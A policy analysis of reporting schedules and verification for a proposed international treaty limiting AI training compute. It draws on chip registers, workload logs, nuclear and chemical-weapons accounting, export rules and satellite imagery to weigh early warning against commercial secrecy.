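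Manufacturers also keep producing new chips, some of which could go straight from the factory to a hidden site. Under the draft treaty, the technical body would coordinate tracking of each new chip from production until it is installed in a declared cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if all new chips entered monitored sites, states would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a global registry in which manufacturers would report their production volumes and sales, giving the verification body figures that don't come from the chips' owners. If manufacturers reported selling 50,000 chips into a country whose register grew by only 45,000, the body would ask about the other 5,000.

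The checks that worked for missiles are less effective for chips because chips are easy to move. A satellite can photograph a missile leaving a factory, but not the contents of an ordinary lorry. Chip shipments therefore need inspectors or reliable records at both ends, which is a good argument for the longer notice in Article V.

### What exporters already report

American export controls on AI chips already produce some of the records a treaty would need. Exporters file details of each shipment electronically before it leaves, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, can read the filings. But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that the bureau's export records show cumulative shipments, not what a site holds now. In effect, the bureau is told when chips are sent to a site but not when they leave it, and it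 receives no inventory for most buyers.

Resale makes this a serious gap. Some customers buy from Nvidia or a server maker, while others buy through distributors and a large network of small resellers. The original seller is generally not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless it knew the reseller meant to divert them. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following the paperwork for every chip would not be feasible.

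One group of buyers, the Data Center Validated End Users, does have to report its inventory. These are data centre operators that the bureau has approved in advance to receive controlled chips, and they must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. That is the same interval as New START's, and it is far too long to give warning of a 117-day training run. The logs are more valuable than the reports, because an operator that keeps a running log could report every month with little extra work, or tell the bureau what it held on any day the bureau chose. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the bureau could require other buyers to keep inventory records too.

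*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would give every advanced chip a unique digital identifier. It argues that companies in the chip trade are fully capable of tracking and reporting transfers. As a first step, it suggests technical working groups to discuss what data centres should report and how governments could share the reports.

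Matching identifiers does not prove that the chips are there. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the alleged scheme, the smugglers set up dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to replace equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection.

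Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests as a highly effective check, though nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls. The customer has to send back the requested chips at short notice, which is hard if it no longer has them. If 5% of a site's chips were missing, a request for 60 random serial numbers would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. The chance is almost the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with 100,000, so the method suits large stocks.

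### Choosing the reference dates

All sites should share the same reference date, because staggered dates would let chips go uncounted. Suppose a company counts site A on 1 January and site B on 1 February. If 5,000 chips are at B on the first date and at A on the second, they appear in neither count. Chips moved between countries with different reference dates could be missed in the same way. Serial numbers would show that an owner had counted a chip twice, but they can't reveal a chip that nobody has listed. States can spread the work by staggering the delivery dates instead, for example with figures for the largest sites due after 10 days and the rest after 30.

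Even with a shared date, an operator could send chips to a hidden site just after one count and bring them back before the next. In 30 days of computing, 10,000 chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 26 times the draft treaty's limit, and the register would show nothing unusual.

Surprise dates would make it riskier to move chips away between reports. The verification body could pick one day at random in each 90-day period and announce it only afterwards, and companies would use their logs to report where their chips were that day. A 30-day absence would have about a one in three chance of being discovered. For a 117-day absence, the chance would be about 88% even if the violator timed it as well as possible. A fixed date every 90 days is certain to fall within the longer absence, but a violator could always time the shorter one to avoid it, so a treaty would do best to use both fixed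 and surprise dates. These figures assume that companies keep accurate logs and cannot rewrite them once they learn the date.

### Which changes need a notice

The 10% rule in the conventional forces treaty would work badly for chips. At a site with 100,000 chips it would allow a state to add almost 10,000 without a notice, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day. At a site with 200 chips it would require a notice for 20. A fixed number of H100-equivalents would be better, and planners can calculate it from the reporting schedule. They can leave a change to the next register if the chips involved could not finish a prohibited run before that register arrived:

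largest change without a notice = FLOP limit ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × (interval + lag))

With a 90-day interval, a 30-day lag and the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, the threshold for notices would be about 98 chips for a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Planners concerned only with runs of 10^26 FLOP could set it near 9,750. Cutting the combined interval and lag from 120 days to 40 would triple both thresholds, so updating registers more often would reduce the number of notices. Adding 30 days to the original 120 for governments to respond would lower the 98-chip threshold to 78.

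The threshold also has to apply to the total change since the last register, or a state could add 90 chips every week without ever sending a notice. The conventional forces treaty measured changes from the last annual exchange, but it did so separately for each unit. Under the same rule, a company with twenty sites of 10,000 chips each could add 999 at every site, or 19,980 in all, without sending a notice. A chip treaty would therefore need a second threshold for the state as a whole. It should also count arrivals and departures separately, since a site that replaces 5,000 old chips with 5,000 faster ones gains capacity while its chip count stays the same.

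If the threshold for a notice were 100 chips, a data centre under construction that received 500 chips a day would trigger one with every delivery. Its owner could instead file a delivery schedule in advance and send notices only when deliveries departed from it. Under New START, each side similarly declared by 20 January how many weapons it planned to convert or destroy that year.

### Temporary moves and chips in transit

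Both weapons treaties allowed short absences. Under New START, a bomber's visit elsewhere needed a notice only if it lasted more than 24 hours. The annual totals of entries and exits under the conventional forces treaty excluded weapons that left the treaty's area and returned within seven days. Seven days is far too long for a large group of chips, since 100,000 of them could perform 6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. A group of 1,000 could perform 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the draft treaty's limit, and about 1,700 would reach the limit. An exemption could therefore be safe for small groups sent away for testing or repair, provided the verification body adds up repeated trips.

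Chips in transit on a reference date are not at any site, so a state could explain a shortage by claiming that the missing chips were being shipped. The simplest remedy is to keep chips on the sender's list until the receiver confirms their arrival. New START did much the same for Russian missiles sent to a test range in Kazakhstan, listing them at the base they had left. The rule matters more for chips because remote checks are weak during transit. Avellar and Grunewald describe a method that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a trusted server, but it reveals little about chips that are being shipped or stored.

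Article V also prohibits rotating small, unmonitored groups of chips among sites to evade monitoring. The ban would be easier to enforce if each register listed the highest and lowest number of chips at every declared site since the previous register. An operator that had sent 10,000 chips away for a month would then have to report the lower count or falsify its log, and inspectors could compare the log with records of deliveries and power use.

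Sites that a state has emptied should also stay on the list. An empty data centre may still have its power supply and cooling, so an operator could refill it quickly between reports. New START kept former weapons facilities open to inspection. The conventional forces treaty required states to keep reporting emptied sites for three years if their armed forces still used them.

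## Scheduling reports on chip use

A chip register can be accurate on every reference date and still miss a prohibited training run. Suppose a declared site holds the same 10,000 H100s on 1 January and 1 April. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, those chips could perform 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in the 90 days between those dates. That is 77 times the limit in their draft treaty, but the two inventories would be identical.

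Chip use is also harder to check afterwards than chip counts. Inspectors who doubt a count can recount the chips, but unless someone logged last month's computing at the time, they would have to infer it from indirect evidence such as electricity bills. A schedule for reporting use therefore has to specify when operators record their work as well as when they report it. The proposals differ most in whether operators would report before, during or after a run.

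### Before a run starts

Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires states to report every training run above 10^22 FLOP before it begins. The report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Staff of the treaty's technical body may examine these at the data centre or through a secure system, and their access is supervised and logged. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, and either country's inspectors can refuse approval or demand changes.

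Article IV sets no minimum notice period and needs none, because nobody may start the chips until the inspectors sign. The lack of a deadline for the inspectors is a more serious omission. An American inspector could delay a Chinese company's lawful run for months by repeatedly asking for changes, and a Chinese inspector could do the same to an American company. The council that oversees the technical body might not settle such a dispute quickly, because it would at first consist of those same two countries and take most decisions by consensus. A deadline for the decision, with written reasons for any refusal, would at least show who was stalling.

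The threshold is low enough to create a lot of work. A site with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in 17 minutes, so it would need about 85 approvals a day if it did only runs of that size. The draft lets the technical body presume approval for runs below 10^24 FLOP in fields such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. For other research, a company could submit a month of similar small runs as one plan and receive a single approval.

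Inspectors can test a list of approved runs, as they can a declared chip count. If they find 5,000 chips training a model, they only have to check whether that run is listed, not work out how large it is.

Operators must also report changes while a run is under way. The technical body approves a set of small modifications in advance, and the operator reports each one when it makes the change. Article IV does not require a report when the run ends, although the technical body can ask for copies of the model, including the finished version. A short completion report with the FLOP actually used would be worth adding, because the technical body could then compare each estimate with the result and learn which companies tend to underestimate.

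### While the chips are running

Article VII covers day-to-day activity at declared sites. It requires states to accept continuous on-site verification of how chips are used in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, including those that only serve customers. The technical body can use methods such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It can also ask operators to declare their workloads, then have some of those workloads rerun to check the declarations. If no available method gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they stay off.

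Scher and colleagues point out that some ordinary industries already work under permanent inspection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. These precedents show that private companies can operate under constant inspection, but they are weaker evidence that it would work for chips. A meat inspector can see what is happening on the line, whereas racks of chips look much the same whatever they are computing.

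Inspectors at a data centre would depend heavily on the operator's declaration of workloads, which they could compare with their measurements. With the algorithms of 2025, for example, training required much more communication between chips than running a finished model. An operator that declared that it was only running models for customers while its chips exchanged data at a high rate would have to explain the discrepancy.

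The draft does not fix how often operators must declare their workloads. The interval particularly affects reruns, because an operator has to keep each workload's code, data and intermediate results until inspectors decide whether to repeat it. With weekly declarations, an operator might need to store a week or two of this material. Quarterly declarations would mean storing several months of it, which would cost more and expose more material to theft.

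If continuous verification worked, it could cut the delay at declared sites to hours. Until the tools for it are ready, governments that reject both resident inspectors and a shutdown will have to rely mainly on reports filed after the work is done.

### After the work: a disclosure every two weeks

Dean and Larsen want AI companies to publish compute reports, and suggest every two weeks as an example, not a firm recommendation. They do not say how soon after each period the report should appear.

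The disclosure would be based on the workload log. An entry for a research workload must include its owner, time window, code and datasets, with links to any other jobs or AI agents it started. An entry for serving customers lists the account, the model, the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and whether the exchange was later used for training. When a company's own staff or agents use a model, the entry links to any research jobs the model launched. Without these links, a training run that agents split into hundreds of small jobs could look like hundreds of unrelated experiments.

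The company then converts the hours on different chips to a common unit, estimates how much of its compute was idle and sorts the rest into categories. The hardest distinction is between research that makes models more capable and research that does not. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. AI classifiers and human staff would sort the compute together.

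Along with the percentages, the company would publish its method, an estimated error rate and the ratios it used to convert between different chips. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure, which must list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Much of the audit therefore has to come before publication, and the lag cannot be shorter than the time the audit takes.

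Frequent disclosure gives the random sample more chances to include a mislabeled project. Suppose a company mislabels a training run as safety research, and the run takes 1% of the compute outside the capabilities category. A sample of 30 projects would have about a 26% chance of including it. That is the chance with a single quarterly disclosure, but over six fortnightly disclosures it rises to about 84%. A quarterly report that described 180 projects would do just as well, but it would come later. Either way, the sample only forces the company to describe the project, and somebody still has to notice that the description is false.

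If the audit took two weeks, the longest delay would be 28 days. That would leave 89 days to stop a run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 chips. On 100,000 chips, the same run would finish more than two weeks before the disclosure appeared.

Reporting chip use in percentages is a poor way to enforce a limit on the size of a run. In 14 days, 100,000 H100s can perform 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so one percentage point is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than Scher and colleagues would allow for a single run. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company with 100,000 H100s could hide seven runs at Scher and colleagues' limit every two weeks.

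This is not a strong objection to their proposal, which concerns shares of compute rather than individual runs. A treaty that limits individual runs would need a different figure from the same log, the total chip-hours spent on each model since its training began. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 hours on an H100. One of Dean and Larsen's sample entries records 96,000 hours on the GB200, a newer and faster Nvidia chip. Even if those hours were on H100s, three such entries for the same model would exceed the limit.

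### The monthly accounts of nuclear plants

Nuclear safeguards have long used reports covering both what a plant holds and what it does. A reactor consumes uranium and produces plutonium, and its operator must record both as inventory changes. The rules are in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for the agency's standard agreement with states.

Under IAEA safeguards, each state reports each month's changes in its nuclear material as soon as possible, and no later than 30 days after the month ends. A change on 1 March can therefore go unreported for about 60 days, until 30 April. Operators also periodically measure all the material on site. The state then has 30 days to send a balance, which compares the new inventory with the last one, adjusted for changes since. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) calls any discrepancy "material unaccounted for" and puts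 the expected amount at zero where operators handle whole items.

The same method would work for chip-hours. A site with 20,000 H100s has 14.4 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its log lists 13.2 million hours of work and 0.9 million idle, 0.3 million are unaccounted for. This is only 2% of the total, but enough for a run of slightly more than 10^24 FLOP. If the register is accurate, the available hours are easy to calculate because they depend only on the number of chips and the calendar. The weak point is idle time, which Dean and Larsen would let companies estimate. In their example it was 7% of all compute, and a violator could claim that busy chips were idle. A treaty should require operators to log idle chips like any other workload, so that inspectors can compare the entries with the electricity used.

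A compute treaty could copy some practical details of the nuclear rules. States may combine small quantities, such as laboratory samples, into a single entry. A company could similarly combine its small jobs, provided that it still gave a total for each model. States base the balance on the data they have when it is due and can correct it later, so missing figures are no excuse for a late report. The IAEA also sends each state a statement twice a year of what it believes the state holds. Under a compute treaty, the verification body could issue similar statements of how much training it had recorded for each model, so that companies would find honest errors before those errors led to accusations.

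A two-month reporting delay would be too long if a state already had plutonium metal, which it could turn into bomb parts in 7–10 days. For early warning, the IAEA also relies on inspectors' visits to plants and on cameras and seals that operate between visits. Monthly accounts of chip use with a 30-day lag would likewise come too late to give early warning of most 10^24 FLOP runs at large sites. They would still help inspectors check whether daily monitoring had missed anything.

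### The yearly cycle for chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a slower reporting cycle, but its declarations cover plans as well as past activity. It sorts chemicals into schedules by the danger they pose. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could contribute to weapons but also have legitimate industrial uses, so its rules are the closest to what a treaty on AI chips would need.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, each state must report a year's production, processing and consumption of these chemicals within 90 days of the end of the year. A batch made on 1 January 2025 could therefore go unreported until 31 March 2026. The state must declare planned activities at least 60 days before the year begins, including the periods when the plant expects to carry them out. If a company later decides to make more, the state must declare the extra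 activity at least five days before it starts.

The treaty can work with such slow reports on past activity because of the plans. Inspectors can time a visit for when a plant should be running and ask questions if they find it making something not in the plan. The international secretariat must choose sites so that nobody can predict exactly when a visit will come, and gives the state at least 48 hours' notice before inspectors arrive. But a site receives no more than two routine inspections a year, so after the second, its operators know that another is unlikely before January.

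Governments need time to collect plans from companies before declaring them. The handbook of the OPCW, which administers the convention, gives states the same 60-day deadline for plans involving Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in larger quantities. The Code of Federal Regulations requires American producers to send their plans to the government by 3 September of the previous year. The international deadline is 2 November, so the government has 60 days to check the forms and pass them on.

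A yearly plan would be harder for an AI company to write than for a chemical company. A chemical company knows roughly how much solvent its customers will buy next year, but an AI company may decide on its next large run after seeing the results of the last one. Many plans would be out of date within weeks, and companies would report most runs under the five-day rule for additions. Plans are also more sensitive than records of past runs, because a rival that learned of a large run six months ahead could try to match it. A plan covering the next month or quarter, with additions five days ahead, would probably suit AI companies better, and only the verification body would need to see it.

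### Rules for companies in the United States and Europe

In September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have required companies to notify it on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October of any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months. Companies would also have reported plans for clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions on topics including safety tests and security, and companies would have had 30 days to answer.

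Since each quarterly notice covered the next six months, most planned runs would have appeared in two notices. A run planned for 1 September would have appeared in those of April and July, so the bureau could have seen in July whether the plan had changed. The rules left a gap for sudden decisions. A company that decided on 16 July to start a run at once could have waited until 15 October to report it. With 100,000 chips, it would have finished a run of 10^26 FLOP by the end of July. A requirement to report additions to plans a few days ahead, as in the chemical weapons rules, would have closed this gap.

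The bureau said it chose quarterly notices to get timely information while making planning easier for companies. It also wanted to know when a company had nothing to report. After any notice of a large run or cluster, a company would have had to confirm each quarter that it had no further plans, until it had done so seven quarters in a row. Such confirmations are useful in a treaty because silence could otherwise mean either that nothing had happened or that a company had failed to report.

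The rule appears never to have been finalized or taken effect. It was still a proposal in November 2024, when AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, collected the text for its summary, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The government has since repealed the executive order that called for the rule, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The bureau had also relied on the Defense Production Act, an older law that lets the government demand information from industry, so a later administration might be able to revive the idea without a new statute.

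Under Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the Act's test for high-impact capabilities, or once the developer knows that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers of such models was due to begin a year later.

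The two weeks can begin as soon as a developer knows that a model will pass the threshold. This is usually before training starts, because companies plan large runs and set aside chips for them well ahead, so the notice may arrive before the run begins. A company with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^25 FLOP after 28 hours. If its two weeks began only then, it could reach 1.3 × 10^26 before it had to tell anyone. A treaty with a similar duty should define what counts as knowing, such as approving the budget or booking the chips, because a company could otherwise claim to have been unsure until the last moment.

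The table compares the deadlines for states and companies that comply. The last column gives the longest time that an activity could go unreported.

| Rule | When the report is due | Longest time unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, Article IV | Before each run above 10^22 FLOP | None |
| Dean and Larsen | Every two weeks, lag not stated | 14 days plus the lag |
| EU AI Act | Within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of knowing that it will | 14 days after passing it |
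| IAEA, inventory changes | Within 30 days of the end of the month | About 60 days |
| US proposal of 2024 | Each quarter, looking six months ahead | About 92 days |
| Chemical weapons, plans | 60 days before the year, additions five days ahead | None |
| Chemical weapons, past activity | Within 90 days of the end of the year | About 455 days |

### What frequent reports cost

Staff time is the easiest cost to estimate, and for large companies it seems small. The US bureau expected its quarterly rule to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or 83 hours per report. If every fortnightly report took as long, a company would spend about 2,170 hours a year, or about one full-time job. Workload logs would contain different information from the bureau's reports, and an outside audit would cost more. But even several employees would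 be a minor expense for a company with 100,000 chips, and software would do most of the logging.

For small operators, a full-time employee would be a noticeable added expense, since the draft treaty covers clusters just above 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Small sites also need less frequent monitoring. A site with 100 chips would take 117 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a quarterly report with a two-week lag would arrive before it finished, though with little time to respond. States could therefore set the reporting interval by the size of the site, as long as an owner with many small sites had to report on all of them together. The chemical weapons rules make a similar distinction by danger. A plant must declare as little as 1 kg of the most dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals, but the threshold for others is a tonne.

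False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem. If 500 declared sites each had a 2% chance of an innocent discrepancy in any report, investigators would face 40 false alarms a year with quarterly reports and 260 with fortnightly ones. They might get used to harmless explanations and accept a false one.

Short periods also make ordinary variation look suspicious. Suppose the share of a site's chips that are idle varies by about 5 percentage points from day to day, for unrelated reasons. Averaged over two weeks, the variation shrinks to 1.3 points, and over 90 days to 0.5. If an operator secretly used 3% of its chips for a prohibited run and logged them as idle, the change would not stand out in the daily figures, but it would be barely noticeable in a two-week average and obvious in a 90-day one. Auditors lose nothing by receiving daily figures, since they can always add them up. They should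 judge the running total as well as each new report, and save urgent questions for changes too large to be chance.

Reports every two weeks are worth having only if the recipient can also resolve most of its questions in about the same time. Under the US proposal, a company had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and another seven to clarify it. These deadlines add up to 51 days, not counting the bureau's own time. On a fortnightly schedule, three more reports would arrive before the bureau had finished with the first.

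Companies will probably resist frequent reporting mainly because it could expose their activities to rivals. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents normally uses half its compute for research, but raises the share to 80% for two weeks to train a new model. Fortnightly reports over twelve weeks would show 50%, 80%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 50%. A rival could see when the run took place and estimate its size at about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A single report for the twelve weeks would show 55%, which might reflect one large run, several small ones or lower customer demand.

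Inspectors, however, would want to see that jump, since the extra compute is 36 times the draft treaty's limit. If rivals and inspectors read the same report, no reporting interval can hide lawful projects from rivals while revealing unlawful ones to inspectors. States could instead send the verification body fortnightly figures for each company and publish only quarterly ones. They could also publish a national total, which would make one company's run harder to see, although it would hide little in a country with only one or two large developers.

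A compute treaty could borrow a nuclear rule to protect particular projects even from the verification body. A state can ask the IAEA to draw a separate accounting boundary around a step in a plant that involves commercial secrets. The state then reports what enters and leaves that area, but not how the material moves inside it. A company could report a secret project as one line, with the total chip-hours for each model and nothing about the data or methods. That would be enough to enforce a limit on FLOP, but not to apply a list of approved techniques like the one in Article IV.

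Delaying the fortnightly figures would not have the same effect as averaging them, because a report that arrives a year late still shows the jump to 80% and the two weeks in which it happened. A longer lag helps only if the information loses its value to rivals before they receive it.

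## How much secrecy a delay buys

One declaration might contain facts that the same lag would protect to very different degrees. A list of data centre addresses is almost as useful to a rival a year late as on the day of the count, because the buildings will still be there. The number of chips inside them goes out of date as their owners buy more. News that a company is halfway through a large training run may matter for only a few weeks, until the run ends and the company starts selling the model.

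### Sensitive facts and short-lived ones

Delaying a declaration does little to protect model weights and algorithms, which are the reason Baker and colleagues rank declarations of use as far more sensitive than declarations of holdings. Algorithms become outdated slowly compared with any delay short enough to still give warning. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a rival that copied a 30-day-old training method would need only about 9% more compute than a company using the latest one. The rival would need twice as much only if the delay exceeded seven months.

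Information about locations goes out of date even more slowly. Brookings, a Washington think tank, warns in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Baker and colleagues suggest deterrence and physical shielding as protection against an enemy that uses a list of sites to choose targets. A reporting lag would hide only new sites, and only until the first report that included them.

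| Fact in a declaration | What makes it out of date | What a rival has after 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Location of a site | Closure of the site | The correct address |
| Training methods and code | Better algorithms | A method that needs over 40% more compute than the latest |
| Total capacity | New chips | A figure about 26% too low |
| Timing of a training run | The end of the run | Usually old news |

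Other states need to know the timing of a training run sooner than any other fact about it, although timing also seems the best candidate for a delay because it stops being sensitive soonest. To keep a lawful 90-day run secret until it ends, a state would have to report it at least 90 days after it started. The same delay would hide a prohibited 90-day run until the model was finished.

### What an old chip count still reveals

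For total capacity, the protection is easy to calculate. If a state's capacity grows by a factor g each year, a figure that is t years old shows this share of the present total:

share shown = g^(−t)

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate (g = 2.5), a 30-day-old figure is about 7% too low. With a 90-day interval and a 30-day lag, the newest figure is 30 days old when it arrives and 120 days old just before the next one. An annual report delivered 90 days late could leave other states with a figure 455 days old.

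The growth rate for sales only approximates growth in declared chips, since states would declare all their chips, not just new ones. According to Epoch AI, total capacity has grown faster, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If sales keep growing at 2.5 times a year, growth in the total should slow towards the same rate as older chips become a smaller part of it. A treaty that capped chip production could bring growth down much further, so the table also includes a rate of 1.1.

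| Age of the figure | Too low by, if g = 2.5 | If g = 3.3 | If g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7% | 9% | 1% |
| 120 days | 26% | 32% | 3% |
| 455 days | 68% | 77% | 11% |

A delay therefore hides least under the strictest treaties, because the chip count hardly changes and an old figure stays nearly accurate. Even at today's growth rates, a delay short enough to give useful warning can't hide much. To give warning of a 117-day training run, the reporting interval and the lag could add up to 87 days at most, and a figure that old is only about 20% too low. A figure would have to be about nine months old to miss half of the present total.

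A rival can also correct an old figure by adjusting for expected growth. If it assumes that compute grows 2.5 times a year, but the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 3.3, its estimate from a 120-day-old total would leave the real total between 7% lower and 10% higher. With a 455-day-old total, the range would be 24% lower to 41% higher. A long delay makes the estimate worse, but much less than the uncorrected percentages suggest.

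Analysts already do this kind of reconstruction for companies. OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres by year, and Epoch AI converts those figures into a number of chips. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes the method, which uses the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year and allows for the time between sale and use. A government with an official count of a rival's chips, even an old one, would start from better data.

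A delay mainly hides departures from the trend. Suppose a state declares 1 million H100-equivalents, and a rival expects it to have 1.35 million 120 days later. If the state has bought twice as many new chips as expected, it has 1.7 million, which is 350,000 more than the rival expects. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, those extra chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three days.

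Some departures embarrass the state concerned without harming others. If export controls had stopped all its purchases, the state would still have 1 million chips while its rival believed it had 1.35 million. A government might reasonably want to hide that weakness, and a lag would help, but it would hide a sudden purchase just as well.

Individual sites depart from the trend more than national totals do because they grow in steps. According to Epoch AI, the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. A figure for one site can be right for months and then suddenly be half the true number. A reporting lag therefore hides more in a register of individual sites than in a national total.

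Change notices can undo even this protection. If a state sends its register 90 days late but gives prompt notice of every chip transfer, a recipient of both can work out the current total, as the American and Russian governments did with missiles. A long lag on the register makes sense only for readers who do not receive the notices.

### What outsiders can already see

Secrecy is worth less if a rival can get the same facts from a satellite. Even without a treaty, anyone can read Epoch AI's figures on 96 large AI data centres, whose computing equipment can draw 15.1 gigawatts in total. Epoch AI estimates that the site with the most computing capacity, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

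Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements, social media and satellite pictures, then looks for permits that describe them. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Analysts count the cooling units and estimate how much heat each can remove to work out roughly how much power the computers inside can use. They then infer the number of chips from the owner's known purchases, assuming chips go into use about three months after their sale.

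For one building at a Google site in Omaha, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But it gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

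That error is close to the error in a declared total that is 120 days old, which understates the current total by a factor of about 1.35 when capacity grows 2.5 times a year. For a large site that analysts have already found, a chip count that arrives four months late may be little better than an estimate from a current satellite image. The count would still show the exact types of chip, which outsiders mostly have to guess.

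Recent satellite images are available, but detailed ones cost money. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent enough to show land clearing and new roofs, but too coarse for counting fans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the cost of a new high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. A volunteer would struggle to pay that, but a government could easily afford it. At $3,000 each, monthly images of all 96 sites would cost about $3.5 million a year.

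Satellite pictures can expose false claims about construction. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of a new data centre were complete. A picture from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. At the original Colossus site, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, although the company had permits for 15.

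Activity inside the buildings is much harder to see. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for tracking construction than continuing activity, because a finished data centre looks much the same from month to month. The images don't show the chips or what they are computing, so a company could replace old chips with faster ones and the roof might look no different. Epoch AI says it often does not know which company uses a site, because rental agreements are secret.

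Outsiders also miss many sites. Epoch AI estimates that its list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15% is older and counts chips rather than computing capacity. They judge that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) but may miss smaller ones. A rival would therefore learn far more from a declaration of small sites than from a declaration of large ones.

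Some countries would also give up more secrecy than others. Most of the sites on Epoch AI's list are in the United States, where local governments often publish building and air-quality permits online. Prompt reports on large American sites would add little to what China could already find out, while reports on Chinese sites might tell the United States a good deal. Chinese negotiators therefore have more reason to ask for a long lag. American negotiators could offer other protection instead, such as limits on who reads the reports.

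### Delayed pictures of a war

Satellite companies have used delays to protect information, most recently in the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Planet Labs normally delivers images to clients almost immediately, but in early March it began holding back new images of the Gulf states for 96 hours, citing the safety of people on the ground (Al-Monitor, 2026).

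A four-day delay might be enough to protect a convoy, but not an airbase. On 10 March, a US satellite company lengthened its image delay from four days to 14 and extended it to Iran and nearby allied bases. The company wanted to stop adversaries from using the images to attack allied personnel and civilians, according to *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026). It had used a 30-day delay during the war in Gaza.

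On 4 April Planet Labs indefinitely stopped releasing images of the region. Shakil (2026) reported that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do the same. According to The Jerusalem Post, the hold covered images taken since 9 March and would last until the war ended. The company allowed case-by-case exceptions for urgent needs. In Space.com's *'It probably will start a precedent'*, an expert worried that the decision would set a bad example for transparency in general.

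In less than a month, a four-day delay had become indefinite. A private company can make such a change by email, but if a state could lengthen its own reporting lag in a crisis, others would lack information when they most wanted it. The treaty text should therefore set a maximum lag. The episode also shows that satellites are an unreliable substitute for declarations. The hold covered the Gulf states, so an analyst using Planet's images to follow the Ajman data centre would have lost access to them.

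Vantor, the other large American provider, limited access instead. It said it could restrict who ordered new pictures of places where allied forces were operating, and who bought old ones. This lets a trusted client see a picture at once while others cannot see it at all. Vantor's managers had to judge which clients to trust, whereas Planet's delay treated most clients alike.

### Missile data that arrived a year late

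New START allowed governments a longer delay. The United States and Russia agreed to exchange recordings of telemetry, the measurements a missile broadcasts about its own performance during a test flight. Under the treaty's schedule, the data could be well over a year old when exchanged.

*New START ABA* sets out the procedure for exchanging launch recordings. Within the first 65 days of each year, the two sides met to discuss the previous year's launches. They then agreed how many to exchange, with the same number for each side and no more than five. Each country chose which of its own launches to share. The annex published by the U.S. Department of Defense required it to hand over the recordings within 60 days of the decision.

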